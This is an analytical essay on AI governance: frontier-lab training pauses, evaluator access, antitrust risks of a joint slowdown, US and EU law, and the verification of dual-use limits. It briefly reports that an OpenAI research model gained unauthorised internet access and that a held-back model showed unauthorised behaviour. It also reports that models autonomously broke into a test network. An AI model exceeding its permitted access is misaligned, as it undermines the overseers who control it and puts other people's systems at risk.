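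OpenAI next paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During the pause, on 28 September, it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against its unauthorised behaviour.

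These decisions count against the simplest race models, in which competition keeps a company with close rivals from stopping. OpenAI paused training without waiting for other companies to do the same, and it held back GPT-6.1, which it could have sold. But the training pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and both followed failures at OpenAI itself. Holding back the model was also partly in OpenAI's business interest, because customers don't want a model that breaks into other people's systems, and the company's chief executive may have to answer for one that does.

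OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because of demand for Astra. A company short of chips can use those freed by a pause to serve paying customers, which makes the pause cheaper.

Sam Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down and that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Taken literally, the second statement would rule out building frontier AI, since nobody can reduce the risk to zero.

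### The September plan

By then the companies were discussing a joint slowdown. Siddiqui reported that Altman had raised the idea of coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals at a staff meeting, though agreement might be difficult. On 12 September, Amodei published a plan with three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees.
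2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Companies could keep training models under the plan, but Amodei wanted them to take enough time to align and safeguard those models, and evaluators to confirm that they had done so. The evaluators would check whether a company was following its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Huamani and Chan explained that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work alongside staff at some banks.

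Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, without waiting for others. Altman called it a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. The commitment was to let outsiders watch, and it did not limit how fast either company could improve its models.

*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed slower development. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reported that he had already proposed a standards body to test frontier models from every company, and that other AI leaders had endorsed it. Musk's post did not commit SpaceXAI to anything, and Google could not be bound by a standards body that did not yet exist.

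In August, Siegler had compared the mood in AI to a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He admitted the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. Racing also has officials who penalise drivers for overtaking. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the White House brought six AI companies together on 29 September, but that the accord they signed on internal controls, audits and board oversight was voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, noted that it created no legally binding rules.

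### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies acted on the promise to admit evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

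Anthropic adopted a practice, and its closest rival, OpenAI, almost immediately promised to match it. This looks like a race to the top, but the companies were also under political pressure. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI, and Berkowitz described a surge of public and congressional outrage. OpenAI might have made the same promise even if Anthropic hadn't gone first. The practice also demands much less of a company than a long delay would, so it is the kind that should spread most easily.

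Evaluators could help with coordination because a company is more likely to keep waiting if someone it trusts can confirm that its rival is waiting too. Amodei considers them the key to verifying any commitment on pace, though so far they have few such commitments to verify. Unlike bank supervisors, evaluators also depend on an invitation from the company, so Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to accept them.

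### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may improve its products as slowly as it likes, but an agreement with a competitor to slow down together may be illegal, because customers lose the improvements that competition would have brought. The agreement doesn't have to be written down. Courts can infer one if a company invites its rivals to join a plan and they knowingly go along.

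Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in California. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing in September to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

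The plaintiffs argue in their complaint that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written that some conversations about safety would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The day after that, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

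The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable. AI companies that justified a joint slowdown by the dangers of racing would be making a similar argument.

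Judges also have good reason to distrust companies that agree to improve their products more slowly. In 1969, the US government accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled the case. Developing those controls faster would have protected the public.

The AI companies have some good answers to antitrust objections. Admitting evaluators doesn't restrict what any company can sell. OpenAI began its August pause before Amodei's essay came out, and had its own reasons for both pauses. Saying that development should be slower is also different from agreeing on a speed. The law generally allows competitors to lobby the government together, even for rules that would restrict competition, so a joint appeal for regulation is safer than a private pact.

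Damages might threaten the companies much less than an injunction, which could forbid them to coordinate their pace at all. If slower progress cost each of 50 million subscribers $1 a month for a year, the loss would be $600 million. Trebled damages would be $1.8 billion, about a thousandth of Anthropic's market value in November.

Congress could solve the problem by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law. Antitrust specialists tend to be wary of exemptions, which can outlast their purpose and protect more than lawmakers intended. The Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress had created to review the law, concluded in its *Report and Recommendations* (2007) that lawmakers should disfavour exemptions.

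Guidance from the enforcement agencies would be quicker and narrower. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that companies could generally share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The agencies could issue similar guidance about safety research, incident reports and testing methods. The Justice Department can also review a specific plan and say whether it intends to sue. But private plaintiffs could still sue, and an agency might hesitate to approve a shared limit on the speed of progress, so companies would probably need legislation for such a limit.

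Antitrust law is especially awkward if the race is a stag hunt, because companies could then succeed by each promising to hold back as long as the others do. When competitors make such promises about how fast they will improve their products, the promises are also evidence of an illegal agreement. The law doesn't stop any company from slowing down alone, though, and Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption suggests that OpenAI didn't think the law prevented all joint safety work.

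### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Some critics think the leading companies would like to keep everyone else behind. Berkowitz reported that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for an end to open source and for putting "enormous technological and economic power" in Anthropic's hands. Mark Zuckerberg had made a related argument in August, while OpenAI was slowing down. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026), he thought the real danger was concentrating AI in a few companies, not AI itself.

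Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on its terms. A limit on the most capable models hurts the leader most. Suppose two companies improve at 14 points a year on some index of capability, and one is 5 points ahead. If the limit halves only the leader's speed, the other company will catch up in less than nine months. But if every developer has to spend $100 million a year on evaluators, audits and documents, the burden is heavier for smaller companies. That amount is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $100 billion a year, but 10 percent for one that takes in $1 billion. Lawmakers could avoid burdening smaller companies this way by exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

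Palihapitiya's worry about open source is harder to answer. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies or add safeguards to all of them. A rule that required developers to keep control of their most capable models would therefore prohibit the way some companies do business but hardly affect Anthropic. The risk may justify such a rule, but the rule would still help Anthropic.

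Musk owns a rival company, but he also benefits from Anthropic's success because it rents a large amount of data centre capacity from him. His support is therefore weak evidence against the critics. But a proposal can serve a company's interests and still reduce the risk, so doubts about Amodei's motives are a reason to let someone else write the rules.

OpenAI's leaders accept part of the critics' argument. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they still want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

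If Zuckerberg thinks that slowing down is the greater danger, Meta has no reason to join a voluntary pact, and the other companies have to decide how long they can wait while Meta continues.

### Has anything slowed?

The public record since September suggests that AI companies are racing more than holding back. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. That score beat the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, and was above the earlier trend. Epoch later found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

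The best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a gain of 5 points would normally take a little over four months. Fable 5.2 appeared roughly two months after GPT-6 Astra. The new record gives no sign that progress has slowed, though a single record doesn't establish a trend, because scores jump when companies release new models.

It also doesn't show that the companies' restraint had no effect. If the acceleration Amodei saw in the summer had doubled the rate to 28 points a year, and restraint had then reduced it to 21, progress would be a quarter slower than without restraint but still well above the old trend. Amodei warned that progress would "still seem fast". Without an agreed figure for how fast is too fast, almost any result would fit that warning.

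Companies had probably done much of the training for the November models before Amodei published his plan. The later measures at his own company, Anthropic, apply to future models. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

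The table lists the main delays that the two companies announced.

| Measure | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August | 2 weeks | Attack on Hugging Face and Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its top models, September | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September | GPT-6.2 Astra followed about 7 weeks later | Unauthorised behaviour |
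| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Precaution |
| Anthropic waits before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Precaution |

Anthropic's pretraining delay is perhaps the best evidence of restraint, because no security incident forced it. Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial when American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up half of a three-month lead. But Lifland estimates that it would slow progress towards automated AI research by only two or three days. If he is right, Anthropic gave up less than the length of the delay suggests, and the world also gained less time.

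At the old rate of improvement, Anthropic's 14-day wait amounts to about half a point on Epoch's index, too little for anyone to notice. But the rule delays internal use of a model, which a delayed public release may not do. When OpenAI holds back a finished model from the public, its own researchers may still be able to use it to build the next one.

Neither company has accepted a limit that would stop it from building much more capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called that standard an aspiration. In November, it reported that it had introduced safety cases and now required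 a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release, though OpenAI still decides whether its own models pass.

A shared limit has proved harder to define. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, in October Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed. The article predicted that the company would discover how hard it is to pace AI at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree. In November, Altman and Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), commenting on the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

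That is too dismissive of the thresholds, which could hold a company back if someone else set them and judged the safeguards. But he has a point about limits that evolve, because a company that wants to continue can argue for a higher limit whenever it nears the old one. Anthropic has already shown how a fixed promise can give way when competitors speed up.

Continuing to wait after a rival had released something better would be a harder test of a company's restraint. Anthropic may face that test soon, because OpenAI has already caught up with Anthropic's best released model, and Amodei has said that Anthropic will postpone its next training run again if it needs more time.

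## Whether domestic politics allows a slower pace

A national law would make that test easier. If every American developer had to wait, none would fall behind another by being careful, and companies don't break antitrust law by obeying a statute. But officials have to want such a law, and that depends on who pressures them and what they expect voters to blame them for.

### Why the public is hard to organise

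The economist Mancur Olson (1965) explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* why a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a much larger one. If a policy would benefit millions of people, each gets the benefit whether or not they helped to win it, and one person's help hardly changes the outcome, so most people do nothing. A few companies that each stand to lose billions have a much stronger reason to act.

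This holds even if each member of the public has much to gain. By the estimate used earlier, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to the average American. Suppose a law would remove that risk, and a $100 donation to the campaign for it raises the law's chance of passing by one in ten million. The donation is worth $3.4 million to Americans as a whole but only one cent to the donor, who will probably keep the $100. Suppose the law would also cost a developer $20 billion in sales. If $50 million of lobbying lowers the law's chances by one percentage point, it saves the company $200 million in expectation, so the company will lobby.

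Officials also have to think about blame. Suppose a president believes that a year's delay carries a 20 percent chance of China visibly taking the lead before the next election, which would lower the president's poll numbers by ten points. Without the delay, there is a 2 percent chance of a serious AI disaster in the same period, which would lower them by 30 points. The expected loss is 2 points with the delay and 0.6 without it, so the president lets development continue, even if the delay would have removed the whole risk of disaster. The possibility of extinction adds nothing to the expected loss, because there would be no election afterward.

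Critics often accuse drug regulators of the opposite bias, too much caution, because a patient killed by an approved drug makes the news and one who dies waiting for approval usually doesn't. How cautious officials are therefore depends a lot on which kind of failure people can see. Anyone can look up which country has the best AI models, while the worst AI disasters are still hypothetical. In September 2026, Newsweek reported that competition with China was producing an unusually broad consensus in Congress about AI legislation, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Incidents like the attack on Hugging Face add pressure for caution because they make a failure to regulate easier to see.

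### What voters did in 2026

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) found that 64 percent of US adults thought development was too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent thought it was too slow. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) reported a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

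People's opinions about AI don't necessarily decide their votes. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and take control in January 2027, but Transformer (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. According to the law firm WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties did campaign on AI, raising job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Congress could address all three without delaying frontier models.

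Voters were far more decisive about data centres. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a CNBC count showing that voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local measures in 10 states on the same day. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. This fits Olson's argument, because a data centre's noise, water use and effect on electricity bills are concentrated on people who live near one another and can stop it with a local vote.

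It is less clear whether these votes will slow AI. A company that can't build in one town can try the next. If enough towns refused, the shortage of computing power would slow alignment research as well as capabilities. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called hostility to data centres largely an outlet for wider economic worries about AI. He thinks AI companies should cover any rise in electricity prices, and Anthropic has pledged to do so. If these payments satisfied the neighbours, the opposition could fade without any change in the pace of development.

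More surprisingly, Transformer found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the 2026 midterms and the pro-safety ones did well. Leading the Future, an industry group, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

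So the side with concentrated interests doesn't always win. It had also lost in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. But Anthropic's donation shows that AI companies have different interests. A company that wants regulation can pay for a campaign that the public would struggle to organise, though it has a good chance of shaping the regulation to suit itself.

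Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely after the election. A bill would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

### Emergency powers and voluntary promises

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. On 2 June 2026, he signed an order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, PPC Land reported. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the new policy but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026).

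Ten days later, on 12 June, the government took a much more forceful step when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed the letter, and called the order unprecedented. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*.

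Anthropic chose to shut the models down for everyone to be sure of complying with the order, which did not require it to go that far. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that AI developers might need ways to check their users' nationality. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

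The restrictions lasted 18 days, longer than either of OpenAI's training pauses. They show that the US government can take a frontier model off the market almost overnight. But the government used a power over exports, which is a poor tool for setting the pace of development. The order didn't stop Anthropic from training new models, and it didn't apply to Anthropic's rivals. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) said the order raised doubts about how the United States would police the most powerful systems.

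The Trump administration refused to help AI companies slow down together. The companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust law, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" here means trying to shield themselves from competitors. That suspicion is reasonable, but the refusal leaves companies that agree on a shared pace open to more lawsuits like the one consumers filed in September.

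The administration preferred a promise. The people who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September were Amodei, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day.) Mascellino lists the four layers of control that the accord asks for:

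1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These measures steer development without slowing it, since a company could put all four layers in place and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed. The accord also can't be enforced in court. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu reported that Amodei described it as just "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the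 companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the same day, Trump backed building more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

Twelve days before the signing, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the dangers worse, but noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The accord does not change what is profitable, and Karpf thinks new technologies develop in whatever direction makes money unless regulation changes that.

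### Binding rules in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of a model that poses a systemic risk must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

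Those duties steer development, but Article 93 of the Act could slow it. It lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $100 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $3 billion, or about 11 days' sales. Losing European customers would probably cost the company more. But even if the Commission kept a model off the European market, the developer could still use it in California to build the next one.

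The Act gave companies time to adjust. The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until August 2026, and models already on sale by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The better-known delay concerns the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. In November 2025, the Commission proposed moving the main deadline for these rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, but it did not propose changing the starting date for the duties on general-purpose models.

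California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is almost entirely about disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They have to publish a safety framework and follow it, and give the state reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report safety concerns. It gives no official the power to hold back a model, and the largest fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with $100 billion in annual revenue takes in in a little over five minutes.

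California had nearly enacted a stronger law. SB 1047, by the same state senator, would have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing a mass-casualty disaster. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53. This is what we would expect from Olson's argument, because companies have less reason to fight a rule that requires paperwork, which costs them little.

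Amodei gives a more generous explanation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have burdened companies while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, expecting the disclosures they required to help lawmakers write better rules later. By June 2026, he thought it was time to write those rules. He proposed that qualified outsiders test powerful models and that the government be able to block unsafe ones, much as it can ground aircraft.

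### Amodei's five principles

In November, Amodei went further again and asked Congress for a law based on five principles. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table draws on the summary in Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

| Principle | What the law would require | Effect on the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Small |
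| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and internal training | Stops models that fail |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like that of employees | None directly |
| Speed limit | A wait before a significantly more capable model can help to improve later ones | Delays the use of each major advance |
| Pacing | Capability thresholds that a company can't pass without matching gains in safety and security | Can stop progress while safety lags |

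The first and third principles resemble existing laws and practices. The others would let someone outside the company make it wait, which neither SB 53 nor the accord does.

The speed limit, the 60- to 90-day waiting period described earlier, is the most specific. It is meant to stop AI models from building their successors unaided, and an expert agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic's 14-day version lets the new model do safety and security work during the wait.

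To write this into law, Congress would first have to define "significantly" more capable. If it chose a gain of 5 points on an index such as Epoch AI's, a company could train a series of models that each gained 4 points over the previous one and never have to wait. Congress could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a waiting period. The second model in the series would then be 8 points ahead and have to wait.

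Congress would also have to decide what counts as improving a future model. Amodei notes that companies have used AI for years to do mundane jobs such as writing code to filter training data. Banning all such uses would disrupt ordinary work, but banning only fully automated uses would leave out most of what is speeding up research now. The exception for safety work is also hard to define, because a tool that helps alignment researchers run experiments faster will usually help capabilities researchers do the same.

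The agency would need enough expertise to judge when a company's models had become too dangerous to use in developing their successors, and enough independence to say so. Amodei's June proposal included protection against political favouritism, which seems wise because the agency's decisions could cost a company billions. That same month, officials froze his own company's models, though they later changed their minds.

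Häggström assumes, generously in his view, that six more generations of Claude will come between the start of recursive self-improvement and the point of no return. If all progress stopped during each wait, a 14-day wait per generation would gain 84 days in total, and the proposed law would gain 12 to 18 months. But companies could keep working with their older models during each wait, which is one reason to prefer the AI Futures Project's estimate that the law would gain about two months. The agency's power to extend the wait may therefore matter more than the initial length.

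Häggström mainly objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless his competitors have to. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei's reluctance to wait alone makes more sense if Anthropic's rivals would take its place, and a law would remove that worry within the United States.

Such a law would affect some rivals immediately. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini model one day before Amodei's essay appeared. Investors did not seem troubled by Anthropic's own delays. Parekh notes that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced them. One morning's trading proves little, and shareholders may have hoped for a law that would hold back competitors.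 But if investors don't punish a company for slowing down, its executives have less reason to lobby against limits.

Amodei wants the federal law to be a floor that states could exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. A floor also matters because Congress can take several years to act, as Amodei complained in June. His own requests went from disclosure in 2025 to speed limits in November 2026. If Congress took two years to pass the November version, companies might by then have automated the research it was meant to slow.

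### The suit to halt development

Some campaigners went to court rather than wait for Congress. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, and their evidence includes the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

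A lawsuit is one way around Olson's problem, since a few organisations can bring it without first mobilising millions of people. But under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, and a future extinction hasn't yet caused anyone such a loss. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify if it had to spend money responding to the practice it is challenging, so the nonprofits may be able to meet this requirement. A judge would then have to decide which models are too advanced to build and what would make it safe to resume. An order would also bind only the companies in the case, leaving others free to catch up.

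The suit could also discourage companies from being frank. An executive who warns about extinction gives these plaintiffs evidence for a court order to stop, and an executive who proposes that rivals slow down together helps the consumers suing under antitrust law. A cautious lawyer would advise executives to say less about both, so voters and officials would learn less about the danger from the people closest to it.

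## Whether limits on a dual-use technology can be checked

Somebody has to check that developers are obeying a limit on AI, whether it comes from a court, a legislature or a treaty. This is hard when a technology is dual-use, meaning that the same capability serves both peaceful and harmful purposes. A rule against the harmful use is easy to write, but an inspector may not be able to tell the two uses apart.

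### One skill for attackers and defenders

Computer security is the clearest example, because people have to find a flaw in a program before they can either repair it or use it to break in. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-software code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

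According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic expected such tools to spread before long, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely. In October, it began offering three tiers of access to its most capable models to security professionals who qualify.

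A ban on the capability would have left the 27-year-old flaw for somebody else to find, and a general release would have helped attackers too. Anthropic compromised by vetting users, because it is often hard to tell their intentions from their requests. Suppose one in 1,000 requests to find flaws comes from a criminal, and a filter blocks 95 percent of criminals' requests and 5 percent of everyone else's. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 95 criminal ones and about 5,000 honest ones. Vetting users avoids many of these mistaken blocks, but it leaves out defenders whom nobody has vetted. It also works badly between governments, since each regards its own security agency as a defender and its rival's as an attacker.

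AI hacking has also become cheap. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built Zero Energy, a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the network took five months to build, and that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

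AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network, so the result doesn't mean that an ordinary customer could do the same to a real company. A company could also spend $168 looking for ways into its own network, but it would then have to close all of them, while an attacker needs only one.

### Why some weapons are easier to limit

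Most weapons are related to technologies with peaceful uses, yet states have managed to limit many weapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe attribute the successes and failures of such limits to two properties of a technology, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

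Inspectors have to examine a technology closely when its military and civilian uses look alike. If the technology is also widespread, close inspection reveals military and commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", where any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating reveals more than states will accept.

They rated 24 military technologies. Some changed category over time, so there are 29 cases. The table shows how many of those cases led to an agreement.

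| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | 2 of 2 | 16 of 16 |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | 3 of 6 | 1 of 5 |

The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no means of verification. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks. Victors imposed three of the 16 agreements on defeated countries. One of the four failures in the dead zone involves motor vehicles, which states may never have wanted to limit. Vaynman and Volpe also did the rating themselves.

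Peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But nuclear plants are expensive, have few uses, and usually stand apart from other industry and military forces, so an inspector who sees everything in one learns little about the country's tanks or car factories. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspections to steal nuclear trade secrets, but they mentioned no wider danger to their security. They also saw inspections as a way to show Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb.

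Limits on biological weapons used to be easier to check. In 1925, states agreed not to use them on the battlefield, where their use is relatively easy to observe. After the discoveries in molecular biology that began in the 1950s, biotechnology spread through much of the civilian economy. An inspector looking for a weapons programme now has to enter laboratories full of valuable commercial secrets, and may find microbes there that have both peaceful and military uses.

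Limits on AI are hard to check on both scales. The same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and any sign of its purpose may be hidden in code that outsiders can't see. Inspectors would need access to the inner workings of systems that companies and armed forces use for many other things. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

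This conclusion may be too pessimistic about a slowdown, because the theory is about banning military uses while allowing civilian ones. A limit on AI capabilities would apply to both, so inspectors wouldn't need to know which use a new model was meant for. But it would also delay civilian benefits, and inspectors would still need to see much that companies and states want to hide.

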